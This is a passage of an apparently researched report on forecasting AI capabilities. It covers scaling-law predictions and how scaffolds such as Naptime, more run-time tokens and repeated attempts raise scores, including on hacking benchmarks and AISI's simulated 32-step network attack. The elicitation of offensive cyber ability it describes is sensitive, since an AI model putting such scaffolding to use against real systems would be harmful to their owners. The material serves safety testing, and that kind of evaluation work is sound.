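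Forecasts within a single training run cover a shorter span of training. In the tiny models that Howe trained, the warning sign appeared after about 84% of the steps needed for the ability to emerge, so he could predict that the ability would emerge at about 1.19 times the step count at which the sign appeared. He fixed this rule in advance, and it gave correct ranges for all five runs with a setting he had not used before. His original rule assumed a fixed delay between the sign and the ability. It failed when he changed the training settings, because halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay.

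For rare behaviour, the relevant scale is the number of requests a model receives. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in 100,000 requests, a test with 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of catching it, but a million requests from users would produce about ten cases. Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely a model was to misbehave on each of a sample of requests, then extrapolated from the highest of these probabilities to much larger numbers of requests. Their method uses tests of a model to predict how that same model will behave in wider use, so it does not predict what a larger model will do.

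Present methods differ widely in how far they can predict, measured by how much more compute the large model uses than the small ones. Forecasts of loss have held for models using 10,000 times as much compute. Forecasts of task scores have held at 1,000 times or more, but only where the small models showed some success or researchers had solutions from which to make hints. For an ability that small models lack entirely, forecasts based on fine-tuning reach about four times the compute.

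### Forecasting the next generation of models

All these methods assume that the large model is trained in much the same way as the small ones. But developers change their methods constantly, and outsiders often don't know how much compute a model used. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) therefore compares models from many developers, using the models' existing test scores as a measure of general ability. In this data, a single underlying factor accounted for around 80% of the variation in scores. To forecast how a new family of models will do on a difficult task, a researcher needs scores for some of its members on easier tests.

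*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates what the best models at each level of compute could achieve after post-training. It uses thousands of openly available models to fit a boundary that 98% of the models in one period should fall below. On four of six tests, the share of models from the next period that fell below this boundary was within two percentage points of 98%.

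This result is weaker than it sounds, because the measure cannot detect a boundary that is much too high. If every new model falls below the boundary, the share is 100%, only two points from the expected 98%, no matter how far above the models the boundary is. The measure is better at detecting forecasts that are too low. On a test of difficult mathematics, more new models than expected exceeded the boundary. A separate statistical model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to size and date suggests that the score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach on that test rose from about 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a broader exam that depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%.

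Better training methods can therefore make forecasts too low, because a forecaster who assumes that a given amount of compute always produces the same ability misses this improvement. This does not always happen, though. When Zhang and colleagues tested another 2,400 models released up to March 2026, the best of them stayed below the old boundary on most of the tests, with mathematics again the main exception. The comparison covered only levels of compute that appeared in the earlier data, so it measured how well forecasts hold over time, not for larger runs.

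### A forecast for January 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted how well the best models would perform a year into the future. They first checked six methods on 38 existing models. The method they chose uses a straight line to predict a model's Elo rating from its release date, then an S-shaped curve to predict its score on a particular test from that rating. The Elo rating measures how often people prefer the model's answers to those of other models. On the existing models, the method's typical error was 9.5 percentage points, but some of the checks covered only two months.

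They applied it to three agent benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent must fix bugs in real software, and in Cybench it must solve cybersecurity challenges. RE-Bench measures research engineering on a scale where 1 is the level of a human expert. For the first two, they made separate forecasts for a simple scaffold and for the best publicly known ones. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with their simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one.

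| Test and conditions | Forecast for January 2026 | Reported score | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best scaffold | 87% | 81% | −6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple scaffold | 54% | 74% | +20 |
| Cybench, best scaffold | 66% | 82% | +16 |

The scores are for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Anthropic reported the first and third, and the SWE-bench team measured the second using a minimal scaffold. Each set-up differs from the one behind the forecast, so differences of a few points mean little. The scores also don't test the RE-Bench forecast of 0.73. A fair check would need a score from the same date on the same tasks, with equal time limits and equally little elicitation.

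Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because most of the models in their data came from before developers began training models to reason at length. Two of the three forecasts in the table were too low, but the best-known one was slightly too high. Part of that overestimate may come from the test, since some of its problems have faulty checks that reject correct repairs.

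The largest error probably came from assuming that simple scaffolds would stay far behind elaborate ones. The forecasts implied a gap of 33 points on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual gap was about 7. By late 2025, developers had trained their models to do much of what elaborate scaffolds once did for them, such as planning a repair and checking it. The result is worrying for safety because the forecast that Pimpale and colleagues presented as the cautious lower estimate missed by the most.

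### Whether the errors lean low

These forecasts erred in both directions, without a strong tendency toward either. Forecasts that were too low include those for the largest Delphi model, Cybench, difficult mathematics and simple scaffolds. Forecasts that were too high include those for the easiest HumanEval problems, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified and Qwen2.5 on AIME, which was by far the largest miss. Owen, and Xu and colleagues, summarised the size of their errors but not the direction, so their results do not show whether forecasts tend to be too low or too high. Counting the low and high forecasts would not show this either, because researchers choose which tests and models to include.

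Whether forecasts were too low or too high depended partly on the circumstances. They tended to be too low when most of the small models scored close to zero or when training methods were improving quickly. They tended to be too high when models were approaching the top of a test, as the S-shaped curves in the previous section would suggest. A very short series of near-zero scores could produce almost any forecast. Dangerous abilities that have not yet appeared mostly resemble the cases where forecasts were too low, so a developer has more reason to expect low forecasts for them than for ordinary test scores. This inference rests on a handful of cases, most of them in mathematics and programming.

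### Frontier models get one run

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones it is meant to help predict. The largest Delphi model was trained with about 1/380 as much compute as Meta's flagship Llama 3 model. Developers have some advantages over academics, since they know their own training methods and have the resources to train many small models well. They can also record a forecast before a run starts. OpenAI said in 2023 that it hoped this would become common practice.

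Developers who predict a large model's abilities from small ones cannot repeat the large run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined five small models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten versions of each that differed only in their random starting points. It builds on earlier evidence that models of the same size often either solve a task reliably or fail it entirely, depending on the starting point, and that a larger share succeed as size increases.

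Suppose that 30% of training runs of a given size produce a model that scores 90% on a task, and the rest produce one that scores zero. The average score is 27%, and a forecaster who trained enough small models might predict it exactly. But the model from a single large run will score either 63 points above that forecast or 27 points below it, so the developer has a 30% chance of greatly underpredicting the model's score even though the forecast is right on average. It would be more useful to forecast the probability of each score than the average. Nobody has shown that frontier models vary this much, and it would be hard to find out because developers train them only once.

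Repeating the small training runs also makes predictions more accurate. When van Adrichem and colleagues used only the runs in the original Delphi series, mostly one at each level of compute, their average prediction error on GSM8K was 10.2 points. When they added runs from different starting points, the error fell to 3.3 points. A developer can get this improvement with little extra compute, because the additional runs are small.

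Post-training adds another source of uncertainty. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models and standard forecasting methods could predict the rest of a training run from its first fifth. They scored each forecast by how much it reduced the error made by repeating the last observed value. On the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, the best forecaster removed 66% of that error. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best removed 43%, and the best that used only the reward curve removed 13%. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail. Most work on scaling laws concerns pretraining rather than post-training, where even the rest of a run already under way is hard to predict.

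## Experiments that give the same model a better scaffold

A developer that forecast its new model's test scores perfectly could still underestimate what the model can do, because the scores also depend on the tools, prompts and scaffold that testers give it. Researchers can measure this dependence by changing these while keeping the model fixed, then repeating the test. In such experiments, the effect has ranged from almost no change to a score many times higher.

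### Gains measured in training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a history quiz may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
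3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with about 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. The original training took about 1.5 × 10²² calculations, and the fine-tuning added roughly 0.1% to that. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had no tools, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ calculations to train, so a model without tools would need more than that to match Toolformer. Dividing 3.1 × 10²³ by 1.5 × 10²² gives a lower bound of about 20 for the compute-equivalent gain. But Toolformer hardly improved on translation, even though it had a translation tool, so the gain there was about 1.

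Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for more than a dozen enhancements, including these:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain on its best test | Fine-tuning, as a share of original training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 | 0.1% | Same |
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 | None | 5 to 50 times |
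| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| An agent scaffold that searches through possible actions | More than 10 | None | 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on programming puzzles the model wrote itself | More than 22 | 0.04% | Same |

These results date from 2023 or earlier, on models far weaker than today's. Most of the enhancements improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost. Those that needed little or no fine-tuning often made the model much more expensive to run. The last row is an early case of self-improvement. The model wrote puzzles and proposed solutions, a program checked the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the correct ones before repeating the cycle.

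Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They took scores from the papers that introduced the enhancements, whose authors had reason to choose tests on which their methods did well. Different teams also trained Toolformer and GPT-3 on different data, so the two models differ in more than tools and compute. Davidson and colleagues found a smaller gain from prompting a model to reason step by step when they re-estimated it using data from more recent models.

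Compute-equivalent gain can also overstate an improvement. Suppose an enhancement adds 6 points to a score. If ten times the training compute would add 20 points, the compute-equivalent gain is 10^(6/20), or about 2. If ten times the compute would add only 2 points, the gain is 10^(6/2), or 1,000. A very large figure may just mean that extra training does little for that task. Davidson and colleagues had this problem with a model fine-tuned on mathematical papers. They calculated a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics test when the model also chose its most common answer from many attempts, and cautioned that some of these estimates looked implausibly high.

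Scaffolds are especially hard to measure this way. A model that can only write text cannot run a program or browse the web, no matter how much compute its developer uses to train it. If a scaffold makes such a task possible for the first time, C′ doesn't exist.

The effect of combining enhancements is also unclear. Three enhancements worth a factor of 10 each would be worth a factor of 1,000 together if their effects multiplied, but Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns, and the little data they had fits this. AlphaCode's developers added six techniques, one after another, to a version of the programming model with a billion parameters. Its score rose from 6.7% to 12.2% overall, but three of the six additions lowered it slightly.

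### Post-training and scaffolds compared

Davidson and colleagues list some enhancements that change a model's weights and others that don't. In a study published in March 2024, METR measured the two kinds separately on GPT-4. It assembled 195 fairly easy agent tasks, such as building a small web server, fixing a faulty computer and researching a question online. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop its agents.

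The raw pretrained version of GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks in a basic scaffold that let it run commands and short programs. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after post-training, completed 30% in the same scaffold. METR calculated the gain as 26 percentage points from the unrounded scores, about as much as its best agent gained when METR replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold, using OpenAI's format for calling tools and adding tools for browsing, editing files and reading images. In the last version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on almost 9,000 human ratings, chose among them. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, each with a margin of error of 6 points, but the increase was not statistically significant. If those errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about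 zero to 16 points. The study is therefore weak evidence that scaffolds add little, and it doesn't support the claim that they add nothing.

METR listed reasons its estimates could be too high or too low. It had spent only a day or two getting the raw model to work as an agent, which probably inflated the gain from OpenAI's post-training. It had also chosen some tasks because a similar agent sometimes succeeded at them, and such tasks can exaggerate the differences between agents. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, and it left several obvious techniques untried. Few of its tasks tested dangerous abilities, on which OpenAI might have done less post-training and left more room for improvement. METR also could not anticipate new training methods, such as the reinforcement learning that later produced models that reason at length.

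Testing the raw GPT-4 model would have missed most of what it could do as an agent a few months later. METR concluded that testers should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before testing it.

### Low scores that a better scaffold overturned

Security tests have produced much larger gains from scaffolds. In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, which includes tests of whether a model can find and demonstrate flaws in small programs. Every model scored poorly, and Meta's researchers concluded that models were unlikely to disrupt this kind of security work at present. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, attributed the low scores to the test. The model was given an entire program and had to reply with only an answer, so it could not reason in writing, run anything or correct an answer that was almost right.

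Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold called Naptime, which gave the model room to reason, tools like those a human researcher uses, and an automatic check on its answers. On one set of problems, scored from 0 to 1, GPT-4 Turbo had averaged 0.05 in Meta's paper and 0.02 when Glazunov and Brand repeated Meta's test. With Naptime, it averaged 0.71 on a single attempt and 1.00 with ten attempts.

The older GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly benefited, scoring 0.19 under Meta's method and 0.21 under Naptime with twenty attempts. Glazunov and Brand suggested that weaker models could not reliably complete the scaffold's many steps in sequence. But the instructions also limited some models' performance. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, improved from 0.26 to 0.72 when the researchers added one sentence that stated the goal more plainly.

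On another set of problems, Glazunov and Brand raised the best score from 0.24 to 0.76, but then found that many of the problems had an easy solution that Meta had not intended. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 with Naptime and twenty attempts. It scored 0.32 with Meta's original prompt, twenty attempts and a better check on the answers. The scaffold therefore contributed 0.23, less than half of the original improvement. They also cautioned that models still needed to improve substantially before such tools would affect the daily work of security researchers, who must first decide where to look.

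The effect of a different model can easily be mistaken for the effect of a better scaffold. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), from Palisade Research, reported solving 95% of the usable puzzles in InterCode-CTF, a high-school-level set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which players solve security puzzles to find a hidden piece of text. An earlier Google DeepMind paper had reported 29%, but it tested Gemini 1.0, while Palisade's main model was GPT-4o. Palisade's researchers took the higher score as a sign that earlier studies had missed much of the models' ability.

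The fairer comparison uses GPT-4o throughout. It solved 30% of the puzzles in the original scaffold, with one attempt of up to ten actions at each. It reached 83% after the team let it see its whole history, installed the software it kept trying to use and had it write out its reasoning before each action. The final 95% also required longer runs, five attempts at each puzzle and plans from a stronger model, o1-preview. When GPT-4o wrote the plans itself, it solved 92%.

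Most of these changes were simple, and a more elaborate scaffold that explored several lines of action in parallel did no better. Some of the 95% may come from memorised answers, since the puzzles were public and one of the team's agents occasionally gave the answer to a different puzzle. But memorised answers would also have helped GPT-4o in the original scaffold, so they are unlikely to explain most of the rise.

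Palisade later invited outsiders to do the same work. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two contests open to AI teams, one with about 400 teams and the other with about 8,000. The best AI entries finished in the top 5% and top 10%, and the pr money totaled $7,500. These results show that outside teams can get strong performance from AI systems at very little cost, and a developer cannot control how hard such teams will try. The placings do not measure the size of an elicitation gap, since that would require a developer's own score for the same models on the same puzzles.

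### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

The clearest recent comparison comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and then plan. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one scaffold (ARC Prize's term is "harness") and 99.9% under another.

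ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. Under the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarizes the record of a long game (compaction).

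| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two widely quoted scores come from different reasoning settings. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, a gain of 36 points. The Provider Adapter run cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run. Astra also scored far higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

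ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the comparable figure because the Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. It also thinks an artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter instead measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them.

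OpenAI had investigated the same problem five weeks earlier, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

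Many reports nonetheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a difference of 92 points. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its publisher, the technology news site TNW, had made this comparison itself. Under the Standard harness, the difference between the models was 55 points, which is still very large. The other 37 points came from the change of harness and reasoning setting, so a forecaster who treated all 92 as progress in the model would overestimate how fast models were improving.

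The higher score better reflects what people can do with Astra, because OpenAI's products already use retained reasoning and compaction. A safety test that used only the Standard harness would have measured Astra in a setup that OpenAI's customers don't normally use.

*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the agent software company Strands Agents, reports an even larger gain, from an official score of 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 99.95% in the company's scaffold. The company is reporting on its own product, and the difference between the scores would show the size of the gain only if both came from the same games.

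### Where the choice of scaffold made little difference

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) suggests that scaffolds are not always this important. It found that commercial coding products did not easily beat the plain scaffolds that independent testers use. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It compared Codex with Triframe, in which copies of the model suggest and rate several actions before one of those actions is carried out.

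To see whether the differences in time horizon could be due to chance, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost exactly the 50% expected if neither scaffold were better. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%, so Codex may have been slightly worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. Less formal tests of earlier models in 2025 had also shown no major improvement.

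METR tested whether too few tokens had held back the commercial products. It gave Claude Code four times as many, and the time horizon barely changed. Another possible explanation, based on the transcripts, is that companies design these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was present. METR accepted that a version of GPT-5 trained specifically for Codex might do better in it, but doubted that this would more than double the time horizon. A doubling would still matter to a developer whose model was close to a capability threshold.

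*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found a similar pattern with three other scaffolds and two models. For a given model, the share of tasks solved differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from chance. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A scaffold can therefore affect how many people can afford to use a model's ability, even if it barely changes the ability itself.

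Other comparisons have found larger effects on scores. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that changing only the scaffold shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs described earlier, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an openly available Chinese model. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the testers' choice that most affects such scores. In a separate review of SWE-bench Verified, it judged that the scaffold matters as much as the model's raw ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026, when the institute upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits. Because all three changed at once, the scaffold's contribution can't be separated from the others.

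These findings are compatible with METR's. Epoch AI reported the largest differences it found between scaffolds, so its comparisons include poor ones, whereas METR compared good scaffolds with each other. Poor scaffolds are also easy to build, as METR's 2024 study showed when two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than its basic scaffold with the same model.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models on a public leaderboard, which runs many of them in both a general-purpose scaffold and one built for the test. Most of the specialised scaffolds improved accuracy, and in the strongest cases they achieved the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. On a set of scientific programming tasks, the specialised scaffold made nearly every model cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, a test of general assistant skills, the specialised scaffold helped some models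 and harmed others.

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge limits in their data. They measured nearly everything against one general-purpose scaffold, and a different baseline would have changed the size of the gains. Some specialised scaffolds may also be too closely fitted to their own test to help elsewhere, which would make them a poor guide to what a model could do on an attacker's task.

### What decides the size of the gain

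Much of the disagreement comes from different starting points. GPT-4 Turbo improved greatly when Naptime let it reason and check its work, because Meta's test had allowed neither. Astra improved when it could remember its earlier reasoning. METR's basic scaffold, by contrast, already let the model act, see the result and try again, so there was less for further additions to fix. Large gains usually come from removing a limit that the testers had imposed, often without realising it.

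Testers can look for such obstacles by reading the transcripts of failed attempts. Turtayev and colleagues noticed that agents often found the hidden text but ran out of turns before they could submit it. OpenAI studied Sol's games and traced its low score to lost memory. In its 2026 comparison, METR found that its scoring software had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces. Suppose an agent fails 70 of 100 tasks, 40 of them because of missing tools, lost history or a limit on turns. Better software might raise its score from 30 to as much as 70. If nearly all the failures came from bad reasoning, a better scaffold would probably add much less. This method finds only the obstacles that testers recognise, and it doesn't estimate how much a new way of organising the work might add.

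The model also has to be good enough to use what the scaffold provides. Davidson and colleagues noted that larger models often gained more from enhancements, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's poor results with Naptime fit that observation. A developer could therefore test a scaffold on one model, find no benefit and wrongly assume that the next model won't benefit either.

One can reasonably argue that this stage is temporary and that the newest models need scaffolds less. Developers now train their models to do much of what elaborate scaffolds once did, which is probably why simple scaffolds did so much better than Pimpale and colleagues had forecast. Epoch AI also found that the choice of scaffold affected weaker models most. In one experiment, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run its own programs, and the model wrote new software for each game, including tools to read the board, search for solutions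 and plan. A model that can do this depends less on people to build its tools.

Astra's results under the two harnesses are the strongest evidence against a simple version of that argument, because Astra was among the most capable models available and changing the harness still added 36 points. Gundlach and colleagues also expect scaffolds to remain important or become more so, partly because a developer can train a model inside its own scaffold and adjust each to suit the other. They could not show that Anthropic already benefits from this, but Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one of their tests. METR saw no such advantage on its own tasks.

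The two views may both be right, because newer models probably have less need of elaborate instructions for breaking up a task but may depend more on the conditions they were trained in, such as a way of storing past reasoning. If so, the risk of underestimating a model shifts from developers to outside testers. A developer's standard set-up will usually include those conditions, while an independent tester who uses one neutral scaffold for every company's models may leave them out. Epoch AI noted that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that one of its models scored 23 points higher on a test of customer-service tasks through the company's own interface than through a widely used standard one.

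Gundlach and colleagues point out that if a model and its scaffold work well only together, stealing just one of them is less useful. If a scaffold works well with any model, a leak could improve many models at once. The software behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026, so developers cannot assume that either scaffolds or model weights will stay private.

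## Experiments that give the same model more compute at run time

Users who can't improve a model's scaffold can still pay for more run-time compute, which in practice means letting the model process more tokens. They can use the tokens for one long attempt, in which the model reasons, tries things out and corrects its mistakes, or for many separate attempts, in the hope that one succeeds.

Giving a model more time on a task used to help little. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, explained in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) that many models used to stop making progress early because they lost track of their work and struggled to recover from failures.

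Reinforcement learning helped to change this. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, let it reason at length, and adjust its weights to make the kind of reasoning that led to right answers more likely. Checking a step or dropping a bad approach often leads to right answers, so the model learns to do both more often, which makes extra tokens useful. Goemans and colleagues credit this training with making models respond to run-time compute. OpenAI's 2024 chart for its reasoning model o1, reproduced in Ord's (2025) *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, shows scores on a mathematics competition rising both with more reinforcement learning and with more compute per question.

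### How repeated attempts add up

If a model solves a task with probability p on each of k independent attempts, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At a 2% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 18% after 10 attempts, just over 50% after 35 and 87% after 100. A tester who stopped after five attempts would have a 90% chance of seeing no success.

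Real gains are usually smaller because a model may fail some tasks no matter how many times it tries, as with the software repairs described earlier. A model that misreads a question once will probably misread it again.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, an older model, solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs. If it had had a one-in-eight chance of solving each problem in each run, it would have solved about 11 different problems across the two runs. It solved eight, because four of the six were the same in both runs.

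Making more attempts also requires a way to recognise the right answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a small Llama 3 model attempt 128 mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. At least one answer was right for 82.9% of the problems after 100 attempts and for 98.4% after 10,000. But when the researchers had to choose one answer without knowing the solution, by taking the most common answer or the one that a second model rated highest, the best method's success rate rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

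Some dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer, are easy to check because the attempt itself shows whether it worked. Others, such as growing a virus, may take weeks to check. Even in hacking, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder, which the formula doesn't account for.

### Forecasting large budgets from small ones

Brown and colleagues define "coverage" as the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software bugs, the coverage of an openly available DeepSeek model rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% in a single attempt. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model fixed 30% of the bugs for about $11 in total, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same scaffold fixed 27% for $51.

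If each bug had had a 15.9% chance per attempt, 20 attempts would have fixed 97% of them. Coverage actually rose much more slowly. For most models and tests, it roughly followed this formula, in which c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are negative constants:

c ≈ exp(ak^b)

This means that −ln c, where c is coverage, follows a power law, falling by the same factor whenever the number of attempts grows tenfold. For the DeepSeek model, −ln c fell from 1.84 to 0.58 over 250 attempts. A power law fitted to those two points alone would predict 70% coverage after 2,500 attempts.

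*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traces the power law to the mixture of problems. For a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, because each attempt multiplies it by 1 − p, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Across many problems, the failure rate falls more slowly, because the model solves the easy ones in the first few attempts and those that remain are increasingly hard.

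Suppose the problems' success probabilities, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share still unsolved after k attempts is then the average of (1 − p)^k, which is 1/(k + 1). That is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99, so roughly ten times the attempts leave a tenth as many problems unsolved. For a single problem with p at 50%, by contrast, the chance of nine failures in a row is only 0.2%. Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that coverage follows a power law with exponent −b when the density of problems with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. A larger share of very hard problems means a smaller b, so coverage rises more slowly.

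The result offers a way to use a small number of attempts per problem to estimate how well a model would do with many more. A tester who makes 100 attempts at each problem usually can't distinguish a problem with a one-in-1,000 chance of success per attempt from an impossible one. But the tester can count the problems with no successes, then fit a distribution of success probabilities to that count and to the success rates on the other problems. On artificial data with a known power law, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this method's error in estimating the exponent was about a tenth of that from ordinary curve fitting.

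The formula assumes that coverage eventually approaches 100%, so it overpredicts when the model can never solve some of the tasks. In an extreme case, Brown and colleagues found that the Pythia models, which were trained on less code than the others, solved none of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each.

### Simulated cyberattacks with larger token budgets

Many short attempts may not succeed where one long attempt would. AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens use as many tokens as one of 100 million, but if the probability of success per attempt, p,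 is zero at 10 million, the repeated-attempt formula gives zero for any number of attempts.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Newer models also completed more steps on the same budget. At 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6.

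AISI and the security company Irregular found a similar effect on shorter hacking tasks. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI warned that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it past a capability threshold.

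AISI estimated the 80% time horizon of the best recent models at about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so a developer that measured this gain on its last model and added the same amount to the new model's score would probably still underestimate the new model.

Outside hacking, the gains vary widely. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five other tests and let them submit answers repeatedly.

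| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software bugs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

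On HealthBench, a token budget 600 times larger made almost no difference, which is the clearest case of extra tokens not helping. McFadyen and colleagues less than doubled the already generous budgets on the two programming tests, so the small gains there are weak evidence about the effect of a tenfold increase. The FrontierMath gain of 11.7 points is also uncertain, because the team used only 12 problems and the gain amounts to between one and two of them. These scores count a task as solved if any submission was right, although a user without the answer might not know which one to keep. In half the runs, the model was told after each submission whether it was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points with this feedback and only 9 without it.

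### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed an average of 22 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the model, with different weights, completed the attack in six of ten attempts.

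The token limit was 100 million both times, so a larger budget can't explain the rise from three completions to six. The completions did depend on a large budget, though, since no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. Under a limit of 10 million, both checkpoints would have scored zero, hiding the difference between them.

Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to show how much better the newer one is. If the two were equally good and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, the newer one would get at least six of those successes by chance about 18% of the time. Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, provides stronger evidence. The earlier checkpoint never completed it, and the newer one did in three of ten attempts.

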